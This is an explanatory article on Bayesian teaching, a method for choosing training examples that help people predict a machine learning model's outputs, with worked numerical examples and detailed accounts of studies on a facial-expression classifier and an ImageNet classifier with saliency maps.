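# Bayesian teaching as a method for explaining machine learning models to people

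## How examples are chosen to explain a model

Bayesian teaching is a method for explaining a machine learning model to people by showing them a few examples. It uses a mathematical model of the human learner to favor examples that would lead such a learner to the conclusion the machine reached. The method comes from cognitive science, where researchers first used it to describe how human teachers pick examples for their pupils. Researchers have since used it and closely related methods to explain image classifiers, software agents and systems that read chest X-rays.

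Machine learning models need explaining because nobody writes their rules by hand. A neural network that sorts photographs adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers fit its training data, and those numbers give a person little idea of how it will label the next photograph. Explanation by examples instead shows a person some cases, usually from the training data, and leaves the person to generalize. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) write in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that this approach is attractive because it suits every type of model and many types of data, and because people are good at working out a principle from a few examples.

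What people learn about a model from examples depends on which examples they see. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a learner who must find a threshold on a line between 0 and 1. To get within 0.001 of it, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples, or about 10 if the learner can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to show only two examples, one just on either side of it.

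Typical examples are often poor for teaching. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, used a topic model, a statistical model that sorts the words of a collection of documents into themes. The model had found 16 themes in the synopses of 1,000 popular films, and they searched for the synopsis that would best teach the theme of war. Their method picked *Apocalypse Now*, while the two synopses with the highest ordinary likelihood were dramas unrelated to war.

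### The equation

Some vocabulary comes first. The *target model* is the machine learning model whose behavior needs explaining. The *target inference*, written Θ, is the particular thing a person should come to believe about it, such as the label it gives to one image. A *teaching set*, x, is the few examples the person sees. The *learner model* is a computable stand-in for the person, which gives the probability of each conclusion after any given examples. The *teacher model* scores teaching sets by how strongly they lead the learner model to the target inference:

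P_T(x|Θ) = P_L(Θ|x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ|x′) P(x′)

The left side is the probability that the teacher model selects the set x to convey Θ. The term P_L(Θ|x) is the learner model's belief in Θ after seeing x, and it has the most influence on which set is selected. P(x) is the weight given to each set before teaching is considered. The sum in the denominator covers every candidate set x′ in a predetermined pool and only rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the pool and P(x) to account for practical limits. A designer can restrict the pool to sets of a few images, to reduce the demand on people's attention, or give complicated explanations a lower weight.

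The learner model is usually Bayesian, which gives the method its name. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each, multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed examples under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Eaves and Shafto show that the score is proportional to the probability of the examples under the target, divided by their average probability under all the hypotheses. A good teaching set is therefore much more probable under the target than under the other hypotheses. A synopsis that is typical of the target theme can score poorly if it is just as typical of other themes.

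### A classifier with one cut-off

For example, a classifier might label objects by size, from 1 to 10, with sizes 1 to 5 negative and sizes 6 to 10 positive, so its cut-off is 5.5. The learner knows that there is a single cut-off and considers nine values equally likely, from 1.5 to 9.5 in steps of 1. The target inference is the true cut-off. Each teaching set consists of one negative and one positive example, which gives 25 possible sets, all with the same weight P(x).

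Suppose this learner treats the sizes as arbitrary and uses the labels only to rule out cut-offs. The pair (5, 6), in which 5 is labelled negative and 6 positive, leaves one possible cut-off, so the learner gives it probability 1. The pair (3, 8) leaves five, from 3.5 to 7.5, so the true one gets 1/5. The pair (1, 10) rules out none, so the true one stays at 1/9. Over all 25 pairs, the probabilities the learner gives the true cut-off add up to about 6.456. Dividing each by that total gives the teacher model's probability of choosing that pair: about 0.155 for (5, 6), 0.031 for (3, 8) and 0.017 for (1, 10).

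If the learner instead does no elimination and places the cut-off halfway between the two examples, (1, 10) works as well as (5, 6), because both pairs have a midpoint of 5.5. Five pairs have this midpoint, and the teacher model picks each with probability 1/5.

| Pair shown | Belief in 5.5 by elimination | Teacher's probability | Belief in 5.5 by halving | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
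| (5, 6) | 1 | 0.155 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (3, 8) | 1/5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.2 |
| (5, 10) | 1/5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 10) | 1/9 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.2 |

The classifier and the pool of examples are the same, but the ranking has changed because the assumed learner is different. The pair (5, 10) was as good as (3, 8) for the learner who eliminates, but it leads the halving learner to 7.5, which is wrong. Wrongly assuming a halving learner is also worse than wrongly assuming an eliminating one. A designer who assumes elimination and shows (5, 6) will teach both kinds of learner, while one who assumes halving may show (1, 10), which teaches an eliminating learner nothing.

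The halving learner has a counterpart in machine learning, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Two points can teach it any straight boundary. They can be any distance apart, as long as the boundary bisects the line between them at a right angle. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) includes an example of a learner who finds similar items hard to tell apart. Zhu adds a penalty that grows as the two items get closer, and the best pair then straddles the threshold with a distance between the items equal to the penalty factor. Somebody who cannot reliably see the difference between a 5 and a 6 would also do better with a pair that is further apart.

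Human teachers do not seem to see the tightest pair as the obvious place to start either. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011) watched people teach a robot a one-dimensional threshold and found three distinct strategies, one of which was consistent with moving from easy cases to hard ones. *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a later set of slides, reports that none of these teachers started at the boundary.

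The best set of examples also depends on the target inference. Suppose the person only has to predict the label of a size-5 object. The pair (5, 10) is enough for the learner who eliminates to do this with certainty, although it raised that learner's probability for the correct cut-off to only 1/5. A person can therefore get an excellent explanation of a single decision and still learn little about the rest of the model.

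### From the rectangle game to explaining AI

The equation comes from a theory of how people teach one another. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman presented the theory in 2008 with a task they called the rectangle game, and Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths developed it at length in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014). In the game, a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks a few points as inside or outside it. A learner sees only the marked points and has to draw the rectangle.

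In this original theory, the teacher and learner reason about each other. The teacher favors examples that would raise the learner's belief in the right rectangle. The learner knows this, and considers how likely a helpful teacher would have been to choose these points for each possible rectangle. That changes which points are most helpful, which changes what the learner should infer, and so on. Shafto and colleagues solve the two equations by repeating the calculation until the answers stop changing. With two points inside the rectangle, teachers should mark opposite corners and learners should draw the tightest rectangle around them. A learner who trusts the teacher can therefore draw a strong conclusion from two examples, whereas a learner given random points needs six particular examples to be certain of the rectangle.

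People came close to this. Eighteen students played the teacher, and, measured per unit of area, 87 percent of their inside points fell in the corners and 97 percent of their outside points fell in the band nearest the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. The fit was weaker when one point was inside and one outside, because only learners who had first been teachers put the inside point in a corner. Later work on other tasks supports the theory's account of teachers. Vélez, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, found that a model that maximizes the learner's belief in the right answer best described the examples 28 people chose.

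Yang and Shafto extended the theory to artificial intelligence in a 2017 machine learning conference paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They proposed replacing the teacher's concept with a trained model's conclusion, and the marked points with subsets of the model's training data. They also simplified the mutual reasoning, calling the result a "one-step approximation" of the earlier theory. The teacher anticipates a learner, but that learner does not know that anyone chose the examples. *Pedagogical learning* (2017), which applies the theory to rules about strings of text, describes three levels: a plain learner, a teacher who chooses examples for that learner, and a second learner who expects such a teacher. Bayesian teaching, as Yang and Shafto define it, includes only the first two.

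The cut-off example shows what the shortcut leaves out. Suppose a learner sees the pair (1, 10) and assumes it was chosen by the teacher model worked out above. That teacher shows (1, 10) with probability 0.017 when the cut-off is 5.5, and with probability 0.039 when the cut-off is 1.5, where there are only nine pairs to choose from. The learner therefore leans toward the extreme cut-offs, and belief in 5.5 drops from 1/9 to about 0.08.

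In another experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 84 people saw three cards with lines on them and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Those who were told that a teacher had picked the cards generalized less broadly than those who were told that the cards were drawn at random, regardless of how the cards had actually been chosen. A person who knows that a system selected certain images as an explanation may well infer more from them than a one-step learner model does. The one-step model makes the calculation much simpler, but even the simpler calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

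### Too many sets to score

Scoring all 25 pairs is easy, but the number of ways to choose m examples out of N grows so fast that scoring every set soon becomes impractical. For example, 1,000 training images contain about 41 billion different sets of four, and the denominator of the equation requires computing what the learner model would infer from each one.

Even a single score can also be infeasible to compute, because the learner model may have to consider every possible interpretation of the examples. Eaves and Shafto give a toy example with two documents of five words each and three possible topics. Each word could belong to any topic, so computing one score exactly requires summing 3^10, or 59,049, terms. For a single document of 60 words and a model with 20 topics, the sum would have 20^60 terms.

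Sampling deals with both problems. The algorithm starts from some teaching set, changes it slightly, for instance by swapping an item, and compares the two sets' scores. In the simplest version, it moves to the new set if that set scores higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old one. The enormous denominator is the same for both sets, so it cancels out of this ratio. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each set about as often as the equation specifies, without listing them all.

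To estimate the scores, Eaves and Shafto average over randomly drawn readings instead of summing over all of them, and they draw likelier readings more often. In the toy case, 1,000 such draws were as informative as about 891 ideal draws, compared with about 239 when the draws ignored likelihood. About 1,000 draws were also enough to estimate the 60-word, 20-topic score to within 5 percent. Documents chosen this way taught a simulated learner a three-topic model better than random documents did. The advantage had mostly disappeared by the fourth document, because by then random documents tend to cover all the topics.

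### Drawing a set or taking the best one

Machine teaching, a neighboring field, also assumes a teacher who knows the answer and a learner who sees only examples, but it treats choosing the examples as an optimization problem. In Zhu's version for Bayesian learners, the teacher looks for the teaching set that minimizes the effort of teaching with that set plus the negative logarithm of the learner's belief in the target. Among sets that require equal effort, the teacher chooses the one that produces the strongest belief. For the learner who eliminates cut-offs, that set is always (5, 6), whereas Bayesian teaching selects that pair only 15.5 percent of the time.

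If the learner model is right, drawing sets at random with the probabilities given by the equation teaches less than always choosing the top set. In the cut-off example, drawing this way leaves the learner with an average belief of 0.39 in the true cut-off, compared with 0.26 for a pair picked blindly and 1 for the best pair. But Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that when the modeled inference does not match the user's, always choosing the top set can produce consistently poor explanations, and varying the sets can do better on average. For example, a system that always shows (5, 6) fails every time with people who cannot tell a 5 from a 6. Varied sets also let researchers test whether examples with higher scores teach people more.

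Shafto and colleagues connect the two approaches by raising the learner's belief to a power before rescaling. A power of 1 gives the equation above, very high powers leave only the best set, and a power of 2 would raise (5, 6) from 0.155 to 0.40. The distinction is not strict in practice either, since Yang, Folke and Shafto count an earlier Bayesian teaching study of an image classifier among the many methods that take the maximum. Some recent work also uses "Bayesian teaching" to mean training language models to imitate a Bayesian model, which is a different method.

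### What "approximate learner" can mean

Researchers may call a learner model approximate for three reasons, and each has its own remedy.

Designers use one kind of approximation when they have chosen a model of the learner but calculating the learner's beliefs exactly would take too long. They replace the exact calculation with sampling, as in Eaves and Shafto's random draws, or with a simpler formula, as in Yang and Shafto's one-step shortcut. More computing time reduces the error from sampling. Researchers can measure that error without human participants by comparing the estimate with the exact answer in cases small enough to solve, as Eaves and Shafto did.

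A learner model can also differ from the people it represents, even if a computer evaluates it exactly. It may include the wrong hypotheses, the wrong priors or the wrong assumptions about how people interpret an example. If the model is *misspecified* in this way, more computation will only find the best examples for the model, not for the people. *Teaching a black-box learner* raises this objection to the idea of an optimal pair of examples for teaching a threshold. A teacher can find that pair only by knowing which hypotheses the learner is considering, and teachers generally don't know this about human learners.

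In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that a fairly good learner model can still be incomplete. Participants taught three short bead patterns by making one necklace of ten beads, each orange or green, that contained all three. The model favors necklaces with few wrong interpretations. For one trio of patterns, a necklace of seven beads in one color followed by three in the other has 13 wrong interpretations, while a more mixed necklace has 46. Learners recovered the patterns better from the model's choices than from random valid necklaces, but they did best with necklaces that other people had made. The model fitted human teachers' choices better once it included a preference for patterns laid out in order from the left. People apparently expect a necklace to be read like a line of text, and the original learner model did not account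 for this.

The remaining possibility is that people do not reason by Bayes' rule at all. A learner model can allow for small departures from the rule and still be Bayesian in form. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) uses a learner with an adjustable parameter. At the parameter's maximum, this is the classical learner, who discards any hypothesis that conflicts with an example. At lower settings the learner is noisier and could still hold some belief in the wrong cut-offs after seeing (5, 6). Larger departures need a different kind of learner model. Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, start from evidence that people sort new items by recalling a few earlier ones, selected partly at random. They had a computer choose training examples under different assumptions about the learner, and people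 performed best after training on the examples chosen for a learner with this limited memory.

The equation also works for learners who do not use Bayes' rule, such as the halving learner, because P_L(Θ|x) can be any rule that turns examples into a probability for each conclusion. A Bayesian learner model can also be useful for people who are not Bayesian, provided that it predicts their conclusions. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

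### Fidelity and the two-alternative task

To test whether examples have explained a model, researchers usually measure *fidelity*, which is how often a person's prediction of the target model's output matches its actual output. Yang, Vong and colleagues measure it with a *two-alternative task*, in which participants see an image and two labels and predict which label the classifier chose. Guessing gives a fidelity of 50 percent. Participants get no feedback on their answers, so any improvement over people who saw no explanation has to come from the explanation.

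Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. In one trial, the image shows a barn, the two labels are "barn" and "flagpole", and the classifier has answered "flagpole". A participant who answers "barn" labels the image correctly but fails to predict the classifier's answer. People easily make this error because, without help, they tend to expect an AI to judge a case as they would, which Yang, Vong and colleagues call belief projection. An explanation that taught people to recognize barns better would not improve fidelity on such a trial.

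The same measure applied to the learner model is *simulated fidelity*, the probability that the learner model, given a teaching set, predicts the target model's output. In the cut-off example, the learner who eliminates has five cut-offs left after the pair (3, 8), and four of them make a size-4 object negative, as the classifier does. Simulated fidelity is 0.8 for size 4, 0.6 for size 5, and 1 for size 1. If people who see (3, 8) do about equally well on all these sizes, or do worse on size 4 than on size 5, they are not learning by elimination, and a teacher model that assumes they are is choosing examples suited to a different kind of learner.

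## Teaching people how a model sorts facial expressions

In *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018) applied Bayesian teaching to a model trained to sort photographs of children's faces by emotion. They picked three faces to illustrate each of the model's categories, then asked people to predict how it would sort other faces. People's predictions were only a few percentage points more accurate when they saw the sets of faces that the teacher model scored highest.

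The photographs come from the Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set (LoBue and Thrasher, 2015), which contains 1,192 pictures of children aged 2 to 8 posing six emotions and a neutral face. Vong and colleagues wanted material that the model could not learn perfectly and that people would not find too easy. They used the 484 open-mouth pictures of the six emotions: 84 angry, 95 disgusted, 61 fearful, 95 happy, 46 sad and 103 surprised. They converted each picture to a grayscale grid of 400 by 400 pixels and compressed its 160,000 brightness values into 75 numbers, which kept more than 84 percent of the variation between pictures.

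### The target model

The target model was probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA). PLDA uses labelled pictures to estimate how much the category averages differ and how much pictures vary within a category, since children have different faces and pose differently. It then combines the original numbers into new features and gives the most weight to those where the category averages are far apart relative to the variation within each category. The averages of six categories can differ in at most five independent directions, so at most five of these features affect how the model sorts a face.

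In this feature space, the pictures in each category follow a bell curve around that category's mean. The category means also follow a bell curve. The model labels a new picture with the category in which that picture would be most probable.

In *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Ioffe (2006) designed PLDA partly to recognize people who were not in the training data. Given one or a few photographs of a stranger, it estimates that person's mean and how uncertain the estimate is. Someone who sees three faces marked "Category A" and has to decide whether a fourth belongs with them has much the same problem, so PLDA is also a natural candidate for a learner model.

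The model's categories did not quite match the emotions the children had posed. It labelled 84 faces as fearful, although only 61 children had posed fear, and 80 as surprised, although 103 had posed surprise. Vong and colleagues selected examples by the model's labels because they wanted to teach what the model had learned. A teaching set for "fearful" could therefore include a child posing something else.

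### A learner who lacks only the category means

The learner model is a copy of the target model without its category means. It has the same features for describing faces and the same values for how much pictures vary within and between categories. From three pictures, it infers only the mean of the category they illustrate. The target inference is the target model's mean for that category, and the teacher model scores a set of three pictures by the probability the learner then assigns to that mean.

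One feature is enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose that pictures within a category have a variance of 1 around their mean, and that the category means have a variance of 4 around zero. After seeing n examples, the learner's best estimate of the category mean is

4n / (4n + 1) × the average of the examples,

and the variance of its belief around that estimate is 4 / (4n + 1). With three examples, the estimate is 12/13 of their average and the variance is 4/13. The learner pulls the average slightly toward zero because it expects category means to lie near zero, and three pictures are not enough to override that expectation entirely.

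If the true mean is 2, a set that averages 2.1 leads the learner to an estimate of about 1.94, and a set that averages 3 leads it to about 2.77. The bell curve around the estimate gives the true mean about 2.6 times as much probability with the first set, so that set's score is higher by the same factor. The best average is 13/12 of 2, or about 2.17. The best examples are therefore, on average, slightly more extreme than the category, which compensates for the learner's caution.

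The score depends only on the average of the three pictures. A set at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 gets the same score as a set at −1, 2.1 and 5.2, although a person might well see the first as three typical faces and the second as a typical face between two odd ones. People who choose examples themselves seem to pay attention to variety, which the score doesn't measure. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compares people's selections with several computational rules for images, and finds that choosing examples that together represent the whole collection comes close to people's choices in how typical and how varied the examples are.

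The model had labelled between 59 and 95 faces with each emotion, so the number of possible sets of three ranged from 32,509 for sadness to 138,415 for disgust. A computer can score all of these sets, so sampling was unnecessary.

### The experiment

Vong and colleagues recruited 105 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read that a robot had learned to sort faces into categories and would provide helpful examples of what it had learned. In each of 120 trials, they saw a target face on the left and two rows of three faces on the right, one for Category A and one for Category B, and said which category the robot would choose for the target face. One row showed the emotion the child in the target image had posed, and the other showed one of the remaining five emotions, picked at random. Nobody told the participants that the categories were emotions, and they received no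 feedback.

Each participant belonged to one of three groups. The helpful group (36 people) saw the highest-scoring sets, the unhelpful group (33) saw the lowest-scoring ones, and the random group (36) saw sets drawn at random from the faces with the right model label. Vong and colleagues write that they excluded 13 people from the analysis for answering too fast, but the group sizes and the reported statistics both correspond to 105 people.

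The analysis covers 88 of the 120 trials. In the other 32, the model had classified the target face as an emotion that was not one of the two answer choices, so neither answer could match its prediction.

Fidelity was 72.5 percent in the helpful group, 69.3 percent in the random group and 66.6 percent in the unhelpful group. The trend across the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.013). Over 88 trials, people in the helpful group made about five more correct predictions than those in the unhelpful group, and about three more than those in the random group. Vong and colleagues report no separate test of helpful against random sets, the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to use the method.

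Fidelity varied much more with the emotion the model had assigned than with the choice of examples. Going by the reported statistics, emotion accounted for roughly nine times as much of the variation as differences between the three groups. Vong and colleagues suggest that better sets helped consistently across emotions, because the test for an interaction between group and emotion just missed significance (p = 0.051). This is weak evidence of consistency, since a result so close to the threshold could easily reflect a real difference in the benefit between emotions.

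They also checked the learner model directly by comparing its simulated fidelity in each trial with the share of people who correctly predicted the model's classification. The correlation was 0.49 over 264 points, one for each trial in each group, so the learner model predicted to some extent which trials people would get right. But some faces are easy whatever examples accompany them. A broad smile may stand out both to a person and to a model that measures pixels, which alone would produce a correlation. The result therefore doesn't show how closely the learner model tracked what people took from the examples.

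### Choosing examples for a category or for a case

Vong and colleagues call the effect of the teaching sets relatively small and offer two possible reasons. One is that the teacher model chose the examples for each category without using the face that people had to judge or the examples in the other row. A set could therefore get a low score for representing its category and still lead people to the right answer.

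The one-feature example shows how this happens. Category A has a true mean of 2, Category B has a true mean of −2, and the target face lies at 1, so the target model puts it in A. The learner estimates both means from the examples, then calculates how probable the face is under each category, allowing for variation among individual faces and its own uncertainty about the means.

| Average of A examples | Average of B examples | Learner's estimated means | Simulated fidelity for the face at 1 |
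|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17 | −2.17 | 2 and −2 | 0.96 |
| 4.33 | −4.33 | 4 and −4 | 0.998 |
| 4.33 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 0.04 |

The first row uses the best possible sets. Each set in the other two rows misplaces its category's mean by 2 and scores about 665 times lower than the best set. The sets in the middle row still help the learner more than the best sets do, because their errors push the two categories further apart and leave the boundary between them at zero. In the last row, both errors go in the same direction, so the boundary moves to 2 and the learner puts the face in the wrong category. The teacher model scores the sets in these two rows equally because it scores each category separately.

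The same thing happened in the experiment, where both the simulated learner and the participants did well in many trials with "unhelpful" sets. The unhelpful group was therefore a poor test of what happens when examples mislead people, and the gap between the groups probably understates how much the choice of examples can matter. Vong and colleagues suggest choosing sets by the simulated learner's performance in the particular trial instead. This would have required a much larger search, because for any two categories there are between 2 and 16 billion ways to pair a set from one with a set from the other.

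Researchers often call an explanation of a model's general behavior *global* and an explanation of a single decision *local*. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists the study of faces as an example of global explanation. Participants in the study of faces, however, had to predict single decisions. A global explanation still has an advantage when a person will meet many new cases without help.

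Examples chosen for their similarity to a case can be less useful for judging that case than typical examples of the predicted class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know, with the label a model had given to each. Some people saw the three training images the model treated as most similar to the digit. Others saw three images close to a typical member of the predicted class. The method used no learner model. People who saw the typical images were correct 70 percent of the time when judging whether the model was right, compared with 65 percent for the others. They were better mainly at spotting errors. On a five-point scale of agreement with the model, they gave its mistakes an average of 2.49, compared with 2.83 for the others, while both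 groups rated its correct answers about the same.

A likely reason is that the nearest neighbors of a misread digit resemble it, which makes the wrong label look right, while typical members of the class make the mismatch visible. But the people in this study had to judge whether the model was correct, whereas the participants who saw the children's faces had to predict its answer. Examples that make a wrong label look plausible make errors harder to catch but could help people predict them, so the best examples for a single case depend on which task the person has.

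### People already knew the emotions

The other reason Vong and colleagues give for the small effect is prior knowledge. Adults have seen many faces, and three more may do little to change how they sort expressions. The learner model starts with no information about where any category lies, but a participant who sees three scowling children can recognize anger at once and apply what they already know about it.

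That knowledge was useful but far from perfect. LoBue and Thrasher asked 100 students to label every picture in the collection with one of seven expressions. Accuracy on the open-mouth pictures of the six emotions ranged from 38 percent for fear to 74 percent for happiness, with sadness at 45 percent. Participants in the teaching experiment had an easier choice, between two categories with examples of each, but they had to work out for themselves that the categories were emotions.

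Prior knowledge was even more valuable because in 78 of the 88 analyzed trials, the model's answer was the emotion that the child had posed. Somebody who recognized every emotion and assumed that the model did too would have reached a fidelity of about 89 percent without learning anything about the model. Only the other ten trials could show whether people had learned to predict its mistakes. The random group's 69.3 percent is well above chance, but this may mostly reflect people's ability to match one angry face with three others. There was no comparison group without examples, and such a group would hardly have been possible, because people could have learned nothing from the category names alone.

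Vong and colleagues suggest trying material that people know less well. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) had 96 people judge a model's labels for both Arabic numerals and Kannada digits, with three similar training images to explain each label. People took longer with the unfamiliar Kannada digits and found it harder to tell the model's correct answers from its errors. Every participant saw examples chosen in the same way, so the study does not establish that well-chosen examples would help more with unfamiliar material. Ford and Keane's 2025 study compared two ways of choosing examples for unfamiliar digits and found a difference of 5 percentage points. That is about the size of the gap between the helpful and unhelpful groups for the faces, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

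Yang and colleagues later studied a classifier of everyday photographs. They scored the examples for each target image and for both categories together, which fixed the earlier problem of choosing sets without regard to the target image. Participants could still draw on prior knowledge because many of the categories were familiar, but the researchers measured how familiar each pair was and used images the model had misclassified in two-thirds of the trials.

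## Predicting an ImageNet classifier: the study with 631 participants

In 2021, Yang and colleagues published a much larger test, in which 631 participants predicted how a neural network would label everyday photographs. People who saw examples and saliency maps were right 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for people who saw no explanation. The group that saw examples and maps was better at predicting the network's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. Most of the improvement on errors seems to have come from the maps, and the method that produced them does not model a human learner.

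### A learner with four photographs

The network is ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "barn" and "Norwich terrier". Yang and colleagues replaced its final layer with PLDA, the statistical model from the study of faces, because PLDA can work out the probability of a label from a few examples, which the original layer cannot do. In the modified network, ResNet-50 turns a photograph into a list of features, and the PLDA layer picks the category that fits them best. Its first choice among all 1,000 categories was correct 52.9 percent of the time. For the experiment, the researchers trained the PLDA layer on 100 of the categories, and this version is the target model.

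As in the study of faces, the learner model is a copy of the target model without its category means. The classifier's label depends on roughly 100,000 training photographs, while the learner is given four, two from each of the trial's two categories. Yang and colleagues chose this network to represent people because it learned from people's labels and reproduces such labels accurately.

In this study, the formula for simulated fidelity is:

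simulated fidelity = f(classifier's label) / [f(classifier's label) + f(other label)]

Here f is how probable the photograph's features are, given the two examples of that label. The learner assigns both labels equal probability before seeing the examples.

Suppose the classifier has mistaken a barn for a flagpole, and photographs vary along one feature, with the same variances as in the faces example (1 within a category and 4 between category means). After seeing two examples of a category, the learner expects its other photographs to follow a bell curve centered on 8/9 of the examples' average, with a variance of 13/9. The barn photograph lies at 0.6, and the flagpole examples average 2.25, so the learner's flagpole curve is centered on 2. If the barn examples average −2.25, the barn curve is centered on −2 and simulated fidelity is 0.84. If they average 1.125, the barn curve is centered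 on 1, much closer to the photograph, and simulated fidelity falls to 0.35. The method therefore favors flagpole examples that resemble the photograph and barn examples that don't when teaching this error.

There are about 100 billion possible sets of four examples from two categories. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs from each category, which gave them a million combinations to score for each photograph. They called a set "helpful" if its simulated fidelity was above 0.8. They selected the "random" sets to spread the scores evenly between 0 and 1 over the 150 trials, rather than simply drawing them at random, so about half of these sets would lead the learner to the wrong prediction.

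### Saliency maps from random masks

The study also treated parts of a photograph as examples. To make a saliency map, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random masks, each of which hides some parts of the photograph and leaves others visible. They ran ResNet-50 on every masked version and recorded the probability it gave to the label they wanted to explain. They then averaged the masks, weighting each by that probability:

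map = Σ (mask × probability of the label with that mask) / Σ (probability of the label with that mask)

A part of the photograph gets a high value if ResNet-50 tends to favor the label when that part is visible.

For example, suppose a photograph has only two parts, a barn and its weathervane, and ResNet-50 labels it "flagpole". The classifier gives that label a probability of 0.1 when only the barn is visible, 0.6 when only the weathervane is visible, 0.7 when both are visible and 0 when neither is. These probabilities add up to 1.4. The weathervane is visible in the masks with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, so its value is (0.6 + 0.7)/1.4, or 0.93. The barn's value is (0.1 + 0.7)/1.4, or 0.57. The map would highlight the weathervane, and a person could guess from it that the classifier had not labelled the photograph "barn".

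Yang and colleagues used the average because the single best mask can leave out part of the evidence. In a photograph of seven goldfish, a mask revealing any one of them may be enough for the label "goldfish", but the average marks all seven.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had already proposed this calculation in *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), without deriving it from teaching. RISE generates the random masks differently and scales the result differently, dividing the weighted sum by the number of masks and by how often each part is visible. This gives 0.65 for the weathervane and 0.40 for the barn. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 review of such methods, interprets a pixel's RISE value as the model's average output when that pixel is visible. The weathervane's 0.65, for example, is the average of 0.6 and 0.7. If the masks reveal every part equally often, the two versions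 differ by the same factor across the whole image, so they highlight the same parts.

In the teaching equation, the mask takes the place of the teaching set and the label is the target inference. Yang, Folke and Shafto point out in their general account of Bayesian teaching that the learner here is ResNet-50. The map therefore marks what would lead the classifier to its label, which may differ from what would lead a person to predict it. Petsiuk and colleagues also tried to keep people out of the evaluation. One of their tests removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's probability for the label falls.

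Such a map can still let a person spot an error. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

The maps in the experiment came from the original ResNet-50, although participants had to predict the labels of the version with the PLDA layer. Both versions have the same features, but they can label a photograph differently. When they do, the map explains a label to which the original network assigned a low probability.

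### The task and the 15 conditions

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 25 who had averaged less than a second per trial. Participants read that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. In each of 150 trials, they guessed which of two labels the robot had chosen for a photograph.

The classifier had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. One of the two options was always the true label. When the classifier was wrong, the other option was its answer, and when it was right, the other was a category it often confused with the true label. The categories included some that were very easy for the classifier and some that were very hard, along with the categories it most often confused with these.

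The conditions varied in three respects:

- Participants saw the names of the categories or only "Category A" and "Category B".
- They saw helpful examples, "random" examples or no examples.
- They saw no maps, maps in the form of a color overlay, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts of the image.

These choices allow 18 combinations, but Yang and colleagues left out the three with neither examples nor category names, where people could only have guessed. The remaining 15 conditions each had between 33 and 76 participants.

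The experiment took about 15 minutes, or six seconds per trial. In the fullest version, each trial had ten images (the photograph, four examples and a map for each of those five), so people can't have studied most of them closely.

### Expecting the AI to agree

Yang and colleagues divided fidelity into two parts to measure belief projection, people's tendency to expect an AI to judge a case as they would. *Sensitivity* is fidelity on the trials where the AI was right, and *specificity* is fidelity on the trials where it was wrong. Someone who recognized every photograph and always expected the AI to agree would have a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero. If the AI was right on 50 trials and wrong on 100, that person's overall fidelity would be 33 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent on all three measures.

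The 76 people who saw category names but no examples or maps had a fidelity of 49.8 percent, but they weren't guessing. They chose the true label in 85.3 percent of the trials the AI got right (their sensitivity) and in 67.5 percent of those it got wrong, which gave them a specificity of 32.5 percent.

This pattern was stronger for familiar categories, as people expected the AI to succeed where they found the task easy. Seven raters judged whether they could match the images in each trial to the right labels, and the familiarity score was the share who said they could. Yang and colleagues analyzed the answers with logistic regression, in which a coefficient β multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by e^β. The coefficient for familiarity was 1.10 when the AI was right and −0.92 when it was wrong. Going from a pair of categories that no rater found familiar to one that all seven did roughly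 tripled the odds of a correct prediction when the AI was right, and lowered them by about 60 percent when it was wrong.

Both results fit belief projection, but they also fit a simpler belief that the AI is usually right, which would also lead participants to answer with their best guess at the true label. That belief was sensible, since participants had read only that the robot "sometimes" made mistakes and got no feedback showing that it was wrong in two trials out of three. Yang and colleagues also never asked participants what they saw in a photograph. They used the true label instead, which is reasonable for barns but less so for two breeds of terrier.

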